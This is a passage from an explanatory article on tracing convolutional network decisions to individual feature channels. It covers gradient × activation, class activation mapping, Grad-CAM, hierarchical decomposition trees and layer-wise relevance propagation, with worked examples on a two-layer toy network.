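# Tracing a convolutional network's decision back through its layers to individual feature channels

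## What does it mean for a channel to contribute to a decision?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that turns an array of pixel values into one score for each class it has learned to recognise. It has a stack of layers, each with tens to thousands of feature channels, and each channel is a map of where in the image one kind of pattern occurs. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and blobs, and those in later layers to textures and parts of objects. To explain a single decision, such as why a network labelled one photograph "gazelle", researchers can ask how much of the "gazelle" score came from each channel. A procedure that computes these contributions, one number per channel, is called an attribution method.

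One practical reason for asking is that a network can reach the correct label from the wrong evidence. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, trained a close relative of the CNN to tell chairs from dalmatians. It classified 94% of test images correctly. When the team traced its decisions back to the pixels, the correct labels for 5 of the 60 test images seemed to depend more on the background than on the animal or the chair. That count came from looking at the pictures, without a formal criterion, but the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

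### From pixels to logits

The basic operation of a CNN is the convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three, that spans all the channels of the layer below. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The responses of one filter at every position make up one channel. A channel's value at one position for a given image is its activation.

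After the sum usually comes a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Some layers then shrink their maps by pooling: max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, average pooling keeps the mean. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, put a whole layer into one line:

output = pooling(ReLU(W · input + b))

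Here W holds the weights and b the biases. Their version also allows activation functions other than ReLU. The formula covers most common image networks, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication in which the same few weights are reused at every position.

The network's final layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually explain the logit rather than the probability. One technical reason, described in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020), is that when a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, the probabilities barely change, so the gradients that many methods rely on shrink towards zero.

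Those slopes are gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation changes by a tiny amount and the rest of its layer stays fixed. A single backward pass through the network, known as backpropagation, computes this gradient for every activation in every layer.

### Contribution is not sensitivity

A channel's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that channel, which can differ from how much the channel contributed, so a large gradient is not enough to call a channel important. Landecker and colleagues illustrate this with the function f = 2x1 + 2x2. At the input (3, −1), the output is 6 − 2 = 4. Both gradients are 2, so f is equally sensitive to x1 and x2, but x1 added 6 to the output and x2 subtracted 2. At (−1, 3), the output and gradients are the same, but the contributions are swapped. Because f is linear,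 its gradients are the same at every input, so they cannot show how much x1 and x2 contributed at a particular one.

Sensitivity describes what would change a score, whereas contribution describes what the score is made of. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. A sensitivity map of the "scooter" score highlighted parts of the empty street, since painting something motorbike-like there would raise the score. That map explains poorly why the score was already high. A map of contributions highlighted the scooter.

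A channel's activation alone is not a reliable measure of its contribution either. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience, calling what a unit responds to its receptive field and what it does to the output its projective field. Activation reflects only the receptive field. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but contributions can be, because the weights in later layers can make even one of the most active channels in a layer lower the logit. Using 50,000 images and the network ResNet-50, they found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, at every layer they examined. They estimated contributions with a gradient-based method, so the finding compares two ways of scoring channels and does not test either against the truth.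 Still, anyone who ranked channels by activation alone would probably include many that hardly matter to the decision.

The simplest score that accounts for both a channel's activation and the logit's sensitivity to it is gradient × activation. For f, it gives the correct contributions, 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × (−1) = −2. A channel has many positions, so its score is the sum of these products over the map. This sum can hide opposing effects, because a channel may raise the logit in one corner of the image and lower it in another. In the early layers of ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones as well. A score near zero in these layers can mean either that the channel has little effect or that its positive and negative effects cancel.

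### The last layer splits exactly

For one layer of one family of networks there is nothing to argue about. The family has a fixed ending: the last convolutional layer, then global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its mean over all positions, then a single linear layer that produces the logits. Write Fk for the mean of channel k and wk for the weight from channel k to the class in question. Then

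logit = w1·F1 + w2·F2 + … + wK·FK + bias

and the contribution of channel k is wk·Fk. This involves no approximation and no choice of method, because the network computes the logit by adding up exactly these terms. Gradient × activation gives the same number. Each position in the channel has gradient wk divided by the number of positions, and multiplying by the activations and summing gives back wk·Fk.

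Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built class activation mapping (CAM) on this equation to locate the evidence for a class in the image. They summed the terms over channels at each position, which gives a heat map for the class. Summing the same terms over positions within each channel instead gives the channel scores. They set the bias to zero and reported little or no effect on classification. They also wrote the pooling as a plain sum. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, include the averaging factor, which changes only the scale of the weights.

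*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) points out that CAM needs a network that ends in pooling and a linear layer. Many networks in 2015 ended differently, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of several well-known models with these two layers and trained the models further. This usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. AlexNet, an early image classifier, lost more. Its first guess was wrong on 42.6% of images before the change and 51.1% after, though adding two convolutional layers brought the error down to 44.9%. ResNet-50 already ends in pooling and a linear layer, so the exact split works on it without modification.

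### Why exactness ends one layer down

Below the last layer, the logit is no longer a plain sum over channels. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and slope 0 when it is negative, so it either passes on a lower channel's effect in full or blocks it, depending on the other channels feeding the same unit. Max pooling also complicates the sum because it passes on only the largest input. Landecker and colleagues treat the maximum as a switch and credit only that input, sharing the credit equally if there is a tie. An input only slightly smaller gets no credit, even though the output would be almost the same if the largest input were removed. The layers above a channel also add biases, which contribute to the logit but don't come from any channel in the lower layer.

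For a single image, we can recover an equation by fixing which ReLUs were active and which position each pooling window chose. The rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) represents the fixed choices as matrices of zeros and ones.

Two layers are enough to see how this works. Call the lower activations gj and the upper ones hk, and let mk be 1 if the ReLU of hk is open and 0 if it is closed. Let vkj be the weight from gj to hk, and ck the bias of hk. Then

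hk = mk · (Σj vkj·gj + ck)

and the logit is y = Σk wk·hk + d, where d is the bias of the last layer. Putting the first line into the second gives

y = Σj (Σk wk·mk·vkj) · gj + Σk wk·mk·ck + d

The bracket in front of gj adds up every open route from gj to the logit, which equals the gradient of y with respect to gj. The first sum is therefore gradient × activation over the lower layer, and the remaining terms are biases, each multiplied by its gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved this identity for a ReLU network decomposed down to its input. Grabska-Barwińska extends it to every layer in between, so the logit equals the gradient × activation of any such layer, summed over that layer, plus the bias terms of all the layers above it.

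The importance of the bias terms varies greatly between networks. Grabska-Barwińska put one photograph of a gazelle through ResNet-50, which gave a logit of 18.3. The gradient × activation sums of its layers were far from that figure, and many were negative. The cause is batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by stored statistics and then shifts it by a learned offset. In a trained network, this acts as a large hidden bias. Srinivas and Fleuret also observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Grabska-Barwińska retrained ResNet-50 while gradually shrinking all its biases to zero. The network kept more than 99% of its performance, and for the gazelle photograph every layer summed to the new logit, 20.2.

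Hesse and colleagues trained networks without biases from the start. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five highest scores, fell from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50 and from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG-16, an older 16-layer network. A designer can therefore make gradient × activation add up to the output with little loss of accuracy. This does not help explain an existing network, because removing its biases produces a different network, which may make its decisions for different reasons.

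The total bias also changes from image to image, because each ck in the equation appears with its switch mk, and the image sets the switches. The bias therefore carries information about what is in the picture and can't be subtracted as a constant. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that one model reached more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with a hundred classes, from its bias term alone. The lower channels supplied none of this bias directly, but they helped turn on the switches that let it through, and it is not obvious how much credit they should get.

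Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the difficulty with a function of one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between 0 and 1 the function equals x, and gradient × input credits x with the whole output. Above 1, f stays at 1 and the gradient is zero. At x = 2 the contributions still sum to the output, but all the credit goes to the constant 1 and none to x. This is correct if the question is whether increasing x slightly would increase the output, but it looks wrong if the question is why the output is 1 and not 0, since f(0) = 0. Methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as the black image that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests, address the second question and do give x credit.

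Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that no list with one score per input can, in general, satisfy both people. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, or D + 1 numbers, and a list of D scores that depends only on the local weights and constant is too short to hold them all. The same argument applies to hidden units, because the network above any hidden layer is also piecewise linear in that layer's activations. Adding an entry for the biases solves the problem but leaves part of the decision unassigned to any channel.

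### Output scores, link scores and what to ask of them

So far "contribution" has meant contribution to the final logit, which we call an output score. Tracing a decision downwards also requires a link score, which measures how much a channel contributed to one particular channel above it. Landecker and colleagues define both scores and combine them to carry credit from layer to layer, so that a unit counts as important if it contributes to other important units. Their link scores are fractions between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 over the inputs of a unit. Cheng and colleagues use amounts rather than fractions. They pick one strong response in an upper channel, use it as the target in place of the logit, and compute gradient × activation for the channels below, averaged over positions.

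Confusing the two kinds of score leads to errors. For example, a channel may be the main contributor to a channel above it that lowers the class logit. The first channel's link score is then large and positive, but its effect on the logit through that route is negative.

The most common requirement for either kind of score is completeness, which means that the scores of a layer add up to the target. Samek and colleagues treat it as the defining condition of a decomposition. Hesse and colleagues list it in its baseline form, where the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Completeness is useful for bookkeeping but is a very weak test, because a rule that always assigned the whole logit to the first channel in the file would satisfy it.

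A score should also have the correct sign, positive if the channel raised the target and negative if it lowered it. This is simple with two classes, because evidence against one is evidence for the other. With a thousand classes, a channel that adds 3 to the logit for "gazelle" may also add 5 to the logit for "impala". Its positive score for "gazelle" is then accurate, even though the channel shifts the choice between the two toward "impala".

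The third requirement is that a channel's score match the effect of removing the channel. If the score is 6, setting the channel to zero and rerunning the network should lower the logit by about 6. Of the three requirements, only this one checks the score against the network's actual behavior. Below the last layer, only experiments can show how well a method meets it, because removing a channel may flip switches that the score treated as fixed.

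Not everyone agrees that completeness matters. Grabska-Barwińska compared heat maps from ResNet-50 with and without biases, found that complete sums did not improve the best maps, and concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. Her test scored each heat map by how much of the image outside the highlighted region could be erased before the label changed. A heat map can correctly highlight a gazelle even if its values don't add up to a meaningful total. Channel scores are harder to use if their sizes have no fixed meaning, because they are meant to measure how much each channel contributes.

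### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two channels in each of two layers is enough to compare the methods. Each channel has a single position, so there is no pooling and nothing to sum over a map. For one particular input the lower channels have the activations

a1 = 2, a2 = 1

and the rest follows:

b1 = ReLU(2·a1 − a2) = ReLU(4 − 1) = 3

b2 = ReLU(a1 + 2·a2 − 2) = ReLU(2 + 2 − 2) = 2

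y = 2·b1 − b2 = 6 − 2 = 4

Both ReLUs are active, and the only bias is the −2 inside b2. The logit y is a weighted sum of the upper channels, as in a network that ends in global average pooling, so it splits exactly into an output score of 6 for b1 and −2 for b2. The example of Landecker and colleagues has the same numbers, though the weights here are 2 and −1. The scores add up to the logit, 4, and have the right signs. They also match the effect of removing each channel, since the logit falls by 6, to −2, without b1 and rises by 2, to 6, without b2.

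In the lower layer, it is harder to say how much of the logit came from a1 and how much from a2. Channel a1 feeds 4 into b1, which raises the logit, and 2 into b2, which lowers it. Channel a2 subtracts 1 from b1 and adds 2 to b2, so it lowers the logit along both routes. The bias raises the logit by lowering b2, and this effect belongs to neither a1 nor a2.

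## How does hierarchical decomposition turn one decision into a tree of channels?

One way to deal with the lower layer is to follow each route from a lower channel to the logit separately before adding anything up. Hierarchical decomposition applies this idea to full-size networks. It splits a class logit into contributions from the channels of the last convolutional layer and keeps the few largest. It then splits each of those channels into contributions from channels further down, again keeps the few largest, and continues until it reaches the early layers. This produces a decomposition tree with the decision at the top and channels that respond to edges and blobs at the bottom.

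Cheng and colleagues, who proposed the method, wanted to know how channels depend on one another. Earlier methods could score a hidden channel's importance for the final output, but those scores don't show that a "face" channel responded because an "eye" channel and a "nose" channel did. The researchers saw two obstacles to finding such links. A network has millions of activations, too many to explain one by one. Some methods also produce a single heat map for a whole layer, so nobody can trace one channel in it to channels in lower layers.

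### One split, step by step

The procedure that makes each split is gradient-based activation propagation, or gAP. It needs a target, which is a single number somewhere in the network. At the top of the tree the target is the class logit. Further down it is the activation of one channel at one position. A split then takes five steps:

1. Run a backward pass from the target to the chosen lower layer. This gives the gradient of the target with respect to every activation in that layer.
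2. Multiply each activation by its gradient. Every lower channel now has a map of products, which shows where in the image it contributed to the target.
3. Average each map over its positions. The average is the channel's link score.
4. Keep the N channels with the highest link scores.
5. In each of these channels, find the position where the map of products peaks. The channel's activation there becomes a new target, and the procedure starts again from step 1.

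Write t for the target, ak(x, y) for the activation of lower channel k at position (x, y), and Z for the number of positions. Steps 2 and 3 are then

Ck(x, y) = ak(x, y) · ∂t/∂ak(x, y)

link score of k = (sum of Ck over all positions) / Z

When the target is the logit, the link score is also an output score, because the channel above is the decision itself.

Step 2 uses the same reasoning that made the last layer split exactly. A strong response has passed its ReLU, so it equals a weighted sum of the activations below it, and the gradients are the weights. Cheng and colleagues write this sum without a bias, but b2 in the small network has a bias of −2. Its link scores are 1 × 2 = 2 from a1 and 2 × 1 = 2 from a2, which add up to 4, while b2 is 2.

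The averaging in step 3 divides every score by Z, the number of positions in the layer's maps. This doesn't change the order of the channels within a layer, and step 4 uses only that order. But a layer's scores add up to the target, apart from biases, only after they are multiplied by Z again. A link score of 0.1 therefore represents a bigger contribution in a layer with large maps than in a layer with small ones.

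In Cheng and colleagues' worked example, VGG-16 labels an image "person". Decomposing that decision leads to channels 389, 277 and 259 of the last convolutional layer. Decomposing channel 277 then leads to channels 131, 255 and 452 of the 512 in a lower layer. The pictures that accompany each channel suggest that the evidence for "person" includes a face and a hand, that the evidence for the face includes an eye, a nose and a lower jaw, and that the evidence from the lowest layers consists of edges and blobs.

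### Adding up the last layer gives Grad-CAM

The first split is closely related to the much better-known Grad-CAM heat map. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) proposed this map in *Grad-CAM* to show which image regions matter for a class, extending class activation mapping to more kinds of network. As *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of a channel and uses this average as the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and applies a ReLU, which leaves only the regions that support the class.

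For a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Cheng and colleagues show that Grad-CAM is the sum of gAP's maps. Every position of channel k then has the same gradient, wk/Z, so averaging changes nothing and Grad-CAM's value at a position, before its final ReLU, is

Σk (wk/Z) · ak(x, y)

Each term of this sum is gAP's Ck(x, y). Grad-CAM adds the channels together to show where the evidence is, while gAP keeps them separate because the tree needs individual channels to split next.

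The equality depends on the layers after the last convolution. In the standard VGG-16, these are fully connected and can weight each position differently. Suppose a channel has two positions with activations 4 and 2, and the gradients there are 1 and 0. gAP's map is then (4, 0). Grad-CAM first averages the gradients to 0.5 and gets (2, 1), which highlights the second position even though a small change there would not move the logit. In such a network, gAP's maps are more faithful to the local gradients, and their sum is similar but not identical to Grad-CAM's map.

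### Keeping the tree small enough to read

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. If every channel in every layer got its own branch, the number of branches at the bottom would be the product of all the layer widths:

512³ × 512³ × 256³ × 128² × 64²

In their 2022 preprint, Cheng and colleagues put the number of pictures at about 2.5 × 10²², but the product is 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹. The error doesn't affect their argument, since either number is far too many for anyone to look through.

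They simplify the tree in two ways. The first is to keep only the top few channels at each split, with N = 3 in their illustrated tree. They justify this by the long-tailed distribution of the scores, in which a small number of channels in a layer make most of the contribution to a given target. They chose three to make the tree easier to read, but in their tests a pared-down network needed 16 channels per split to match the original network's answers on almost every image.

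The second simplification is to skip layers. VGG-16's convolutional layers form five stages, and the feature maps stay the same size within a stage and shrink between stages. The tree uses only the last layer of each stage. In a layer name such as conv5_3, the first number is the stage and the second is the layer's position within it.

| Layer | Channels | Nodes with N = 3 | Nodes with every channel kept |
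|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_3 | 512 | 3 | 512 |
| conv4_3 | 512 | 9 | 262,144 |
| conv3_3 | 256 | 27 | 67 million |
| conv2_2 | 128 | 81 | 8.6 billion |
| conv1_2 | 64 | 243 | 550 billion |

Skipping layers and keeping only three channels per node gives a tree with 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 nodes below the decision. Building it takes 121 backward passes, one for the decision and one for each node above the bottom row. Both reductions are needed. Skipping layers but keeping every channel leaves 550 billion nodes in the bottom row, and keeping three channels but visiting all 13 layers gives a tree of about 2.4 million nodes. Even 363 pictures are a lot to take in, and Cheng and colleagues also built an interactive version in which the user chooses which channel to split next.

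The bottom row has 243 nodes, but conv1_2 has only 64 channels, so the same channels must appear many times under different parents. We would expect this repetition if many later channels reuse the same edge detectors. Because of it, counting nodes overstates how many separate pieces of evidence there are. To judge how much one early channel matters to the decision, a reader would have to combine all its appearances, which are scattered across the tree.

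Some duplication also occurs within a single split. Cheng and colleagues found that in high layers many channels have maps that are active in nearly the same places. Before drawing the tree, they turn each map into a mask and, for each pair of masks, divide the area the two share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds 0.9, they drop the channel with the lower score. This makes the tree easier to read, but the masks cannot distinguish two channels that respond to different things at the same place, such as the colour and the texture of a coat.

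Skipping layers hides the separate routes between channels but keeps their total, whereas dropping channels removes routes from the total. For example, a link score from conv5_3 to conv4_3 spans two other convolutional layers and a pooling step, and the backward pass adds up every open route through them, including routes that oppose each other. Skipping layers has a weaker theoretical basis, though, because the derivation covers only neighbouring layers. For layers a stage apart, Cheng and colleagues rely on experiment, chiefly on a strong correlation between these scores and the effect of removing channels.

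### Four routes through the small network

The small network shows what goes missing when a tree drops channels. Each lower channel reaches the logit by two routes, one through b1 and one through b2. The contribution along a route is the lower activation multiplied by the two weights it passes:

| Route | Calculation | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|
| a1 through b1 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |
| a2 through b1 | 1 × (−1) × 2 | −2 |
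| a1 through b2 | 2 × 1 × (−1) | −2 |
| a2 through b2 | 1 × 2 × (−1) | −2 |
| bias of b2 | (−2) × (−1) | 2 |

The five entries add up to 4, the value of the logit. Adding the two routes of each channel gives an output score of 8 − 2 = 6 for a1 and −2 − 2 = −4 for a2. Gradient × activation gives the same scores directly, since the gradients of y are 3 for a1 and −4 for a2. A complete tree therefore contains the direct scores and also shows how each one splits between routes. For a1, the score of 6 combines 8 from one route with −2 from the other.

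One can also compute the path scores from the link scores, as one would in a real tree, by multiplying the upper channel's output score by the link score and dividing by the upper channel's activation. For a1 through b1, this gives 6 × 4/3 = 8. The fraction is larger than 1 because a2 lowers b1's activation, so a1's contribution is larger than the activation itself.

With N = 1, the first split keeps b1, because its score of 6 is higher than b2's −2. The second keeps a1, because its link score of 4 is higher than a2's −1. This leaves a single path with a score of 8, although a1's output score is 6. The tree omits a1's other route, which lowers the logit, because that route runs through b2, which was discarded at the first split.

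The error can be large enough to reverse the sign. Suppose the weight from b2 to the logit were −5 instead of −1. The logit would be 6 − 10 = −4, and the route from a1 through b2 would contribute −10. The output score of a1 would then be 8 − 10 = −2, so a1 would count against the class under gradient × activation. The tree with N = 1 would be unchanged, still showing a1 as the main support for the decision with a score of 8.

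With two channels per layer, setting N = 2 solves the problem. In a layer of 512 channels it usually won't help, because gAP picks the highest link scores and the top three will nearly always be positive. Each split leaves out the channels that lower the target, along with everything beneath them. The tree therefore shows how the network built up its evidence for a class, but almost none of the evidence against it. Ranking channels by the absolute value of their scores would include some of the opposing channels. In the altered network, it would pick b2 first, since −10 has a larger absolute value than 6.

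Below the first split, the branches show only link scores, so a reader has to combine the scores along the path, as above, to relate a lower channel to the decision. Cheng and colleagues pass the importance of upper channels down to lower ones when they remove channels to compare gAP with other methods, but the order of the branches in the drawn tree depends only on link scores.

### Following only the peak

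Step 5 also discards information, because a channel's link score covers all its positions but the next split starts from only one. Suppose an upper channel contributes 5, 4 and 4 at three positions. The response at the first position comes entirely from a lower channel p, and the responses at the other two come entirely from a lower channel q. Of the total of 13, p accounts for 5 and q for 8. gAP continues down only from the peak, which is the first position, so it shows p as the upper channel's only support and omits q.

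Cheng and colleagues choose the peak because much of a channel's map may be irrelevant to the decision, and because using a single position limits the number of pictures. They sensibly look for the peak in the map of products rather than in the raw activations, since the strongest activation can be at a position that doesn't affect the target. If the contributions cluster in one small area, following the peak probably loses little, because neighbouring positions depend on nearly the same part of the image. Following the peak is riskier when the photograph contains two faces, or when a channel responds to a texture that covers half the picture.

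A backward pass can start from a weighted sum of all the positions as easily as from one of them, so computing time does not force the choice of a single position. In the example, a pass from the weighted sum would recover the 5 and the 8. However, the branch would no longer belong to one place in the image, so it would be harder to illustrate.

### Using a tree to diagnose a decision

A tree can help explain a mistake. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog "cat", and decomposing the "cat" logit shows that one channel supplies a third of the contribution, with its peak on the dog's ear. This suggests that the ear caused the "cat" label, and covering the ear and running the network again would test that.

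If covering the ear changed the label to "dog", that would be better evidence than the tree alone. It would not isolate the channel, since every other channel that responds to the ear would lose that input too, and the covering would add something new to the image. Setting the channel to zero and leaving the photograph unchanged would test that channel more directly.

A figure like "a third of the contribution" depends heavily on the denominator when some channels lower the logit. In the small network, b1 contributes 6 to a logit of 4, which is 150% of the logit but 100% of the positive contributions.

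A channel that raises the "cat" logit may raise the "dog" logit just as much. Since gAP accepts any number as its target, one could start from the difference between the two logits, so that channels that raise both equally would drop out.

One could analyze an adversarial example, an image altered to fool a network, in the same way. The alteration is often too slight for people to notice. Decomposing the logit for the wrong label could show which channels supply the false evidence, and a tree for the original photograph would provide a comparison. This should work best if the alteration acts through a few channels. If it changes hundreds of them slightly, a tree with three branches per split will miss most of the effect.

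How informative a branch is also depends on its depth. Cheng and colleagues count the channels in each layer that contribute positively to the target above. In conv1_2, nearly all 64 channels do. In conv5_3, far fewer than the 512 available contribute positively to the final decision, and a smaller proportion of channels accounts for most of the contribution. They consider this consistent with the usual view that late channels are more specific to particular classes, while early ones are used for almost everything. The upper branches of a tree are therefore the most informative. Three channels from conv5_3 may show a good deal about what distinguishes this decision from others, whereas three from conv1_2 represent a layer in which almost every channel contributed, and many would have contributed for another image too.

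### Are the maps and pictures about the network at all?

A heat map can look convincing simply because it follows the outlines in the photograph. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to catch this. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels, and compares their maps. If the maps are much the same either way, they can't explain what the network learned.

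Cheng and colleagues ran both tests, using ResNet-18 for the first. To get one map per image, they continued the decomposition down to the pixels and added up the gradients from all the splits. They compared the maps by rank correlation, which looks at how the pixels rank rather than at their values. The correlations were low in both tests, so gAP's maps depend on both the weights and the labels.

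This rules out only one kind of failure. A method that produced random noise would also show a low correlation, so passing the tests does not make a map correct. The tests also covered summed gradients, while the tree depends on link scores and the choice of a few channels. The removal experiments are more relevant to those.

Cheng and colleagues make the pictures in the tree with a separate procedure, Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp images of the part of the photograph that a channel responded to. As *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* explains, Guided Backpropagation changes the ordinary backward pass by discarding negative gradients at each ReLU. The randomisation tests of gAP's summed gradients therefore do not show that these pictures are reliable.

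The small network gives a reason to worry about the pictures Guided Backpropagation produces. The ordinary gradients of y are 3 for a1 and −4 for a2. Guided Backpropagation starts with gradients of 2 for b1 and −1 for b2, and discards the −1. The remaining route through b1 gives 4 for a1 and −2 for a2. If a2 comes out of a ReLU, as it would in a CNN, the −2 is also discarded at the next step. If the weight on b2 is again changed from −1 to −5, the logit falls from 4 to −4 and the ordinary gradients become −1 and −12. Increasing a1 now lowers the logit instead of raising it, but the guided result stays the same.

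This is an extreme case, and a misleading picture cannot change which channels appear in the tree, because gAP has already chosen the channels and positions by ordinary gradients, though it can affect what people think those channels mean. Fine-grained pictures have a similar role in Selvaraju and colleagues' Guided Grad-CAM, which combines them with the coarse heat map to produce a detailed, class-specific result. In either method it seems safer to take the location from the map of products and treat the sharp details as an illustration.

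### From channels to meanings

Cheng and colleagues describe their decomposition as an approximation to the original model. Even in the small network, the tree is exact only if it keeps every route and the bias. In a real network, the approximation's accuracy depends on N, on how far apart the chosen layers are, and on how much each channel contributes away from its peak.

A person also has to interpret the tree. gAP supplies a channel number, a score and a place in the image, but someone has to look at the pictures and decide that a given channel means "nose". Some channels will not correspond to anything with a name, and merging overlapping maps assumes that channels active in the same place share a meaning. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, instead look for concepts that people can interpret within each layer, without using any labels. Their method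 then assigns weights to the connections between concepts in different layers, so the nodes of its graph need not be single channels.

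## How does relevance propagation share out the decision among channels?

Relevance propagation keeps every channel, whereas a decomposition tree drops most of them at each split. It divides the logit among the channels of the last layer, then divides each channel's portion among the channels that feed it, and adds up the portions that reach the same channel by different routes. Every channel in every layer therefore gets one output score. The methods in this family differ mainly in how they divide a unit's portion among its inputs. This choice matters because under some rules a channel that worked against the decision gets a score of zero.

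### Shares between zero and one

Landecker and colleagues proposed an early version called contribution propagation. In their method,

contribution of i = sum over all units j that i feeds of (share of i in j) × (contribution of j)

Each share lies between 0 and 1, and the shares of j's inputs add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same as it is passed down. The top layer is a linear classifier, where a feature's contribution is its value times its weight and can be negative.

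Their network has pattern units and pooling units, and each kind needs its own way of computing shares. Pattern units compare their inputs with a stored pattern and respond more strongly to closer matches. An input at distance d from its stored value gets a share proportional to exp(−β·d²), where β sets how quickly the response falls with distance. With β = 5, three inputs at squared distances of 0, 0.1 and 1 get shares of about 62%, 38% and 0.4%. In a pooling unit, the largest input gets all the relevance.

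The team tested contribution propagation on a task with a known answer. They gave a network two stored patterns, the corner of an "L" and the corner of an inverted "L", and trained its classifier on ten noisy images of each shape. The test images contained nine shapes in a grid, including one "L" and one inverted "L", so neither class should have won, and the classifier's score was close to the boundary. The method gave positive values to the pixels around the "L" and negative values of nearly the same total size to those around the inverted "L", which showed that the score was near zero because two pieces of evidence cancelled. This was an easy case, with only two stored patterns and well-separated shapes, and it tested whether the method assigned contributions to the right pixels more than whether the amounts were right.

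Contribution propagation cannot record that an input lowered a unit's response. Such an input gets a small share or none, and negative values can enter only at the top classifier. Landecker and colleagues left convolutions, which have negative weights, for future work. In the small network, a2 subtracts 1 from b1, and a share between 0 and 1 cannot express that.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

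Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) removes that restriction. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined it by a set of constraints, which many different rules can satisfy. Each unit has a relevance, its portion of the output, and sends a message to each of its inputs. A unit's relevance must equal both the sum of the messages it receives from above and the sum of the messages it sends down. The relevances of every layer therefore add up to the output, a property called conservation, which is the same as completeness.

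Bach and colleagues point out that a rule can satisfy conservation and still be bad. One of their example rules divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. In the small network, b1 and b2 contribute 6 and −2 to a logit of 4, so this rule would give b1 three quarters of the logit, or 3, and b2 the remaining 1. The scores add up to 4, but b2 gets a positive score even though it lowers the logit.

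Their basic rule uses the signed contributions instead. Write ai for the activation of input i, wij for its weight into unit j, and zj for the total input to j before the ReLU. Then

zij = ai · wij

Ri = Σj (zij / zj) · Rj

The fraction can be negative or larger than 1. If unit j has positive relevance, an input that lowered j's activation correctly gets negative relevance from it. If j counted against the class and so has negative relevance, such an input correctly gets positive relevance.

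The ReLU does not appear in the formula because relevance passes through it unchanged. A closed ReLU outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and has no relevance to pass on. Max pooling can be treated as the limit of a generalised mean that gives more and more weight to the largest input. In that limit, the largest input receives all the relevance, as in contribution propagation.

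Bach and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and decomposed its score for "6" on an image of a 2. The lower part of the 2 had high positive relevance because a 6 has strokes there too. The upper arc, which a 6 lacks, had negative relevance that outweighed the positive relevance of the lower part.

In a convolutional layer, every activation gets its own relevance, and a channel's output score is the sum of these relevances over its positions. Opposing effects in different parts of the image can cancel out in this sum. The same can happen with gradient × activation, which the basic rule reproduces in a ReLU network if the biases stay in the denominators.

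### Where the bias goes

The total input zj includes the bias of unit j, so the messages to the inputs do not quite add up to Rj. Bach and colleagues give their sum as

Rj · (1 − bias of j / zj)

and describe the rest as absorbed or injected by the bias.

In the small network, b1 has a relevance of 6 and a total input of 3, of which 4 comes from a1 and −1 from a2. It therefore sends 6 × 4/3 = 8 to a1 and 6 × (−1/3) = −2 to a2. The messages from b2 work the same way. Every message equals the contribution of the matching route in the decomposition tree, so the messages add up to the same scores as before, 6 for a1 and −4 for a2, with 2 left over for the bias.

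Bach and colleagues allow sharing that 2 out among the inputs, which makes the channel scores add up to the logit. A common way to do this is to leave the bias out of the denominator. The inputs to b2 then add up to 4, with 2 from each channel, so a1 and a2 each get half of b2's relevance of −2. Their scores become 8 − 1 = 7 and −2 − 1 = −3, which add up to 4.

The second pair of scores is tidier but not clearly more accurate, since nothing in the network determines how much of a bias belongs to each input. Leaving the bias out of the denominator can also make the scores very large. Suppose a unit receives 5 and −4.9 from two inputs and 0.9 from its bias, so its activation is 1, and its relevance is also 1. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs get 5 and −4.9. Without it, the denominator is 0.1 and they get 50 and −49. These scores still add up to 1, but each is ten times what the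 input contributed.

### Rules that keep the numbers under control

The epsilon rule deals with small denominators by making them larger. It adds a constant ε to zj when zj is positive and subtracts it when zj is negative:

Ri = Σj zij / (zj ± ε) · Rj

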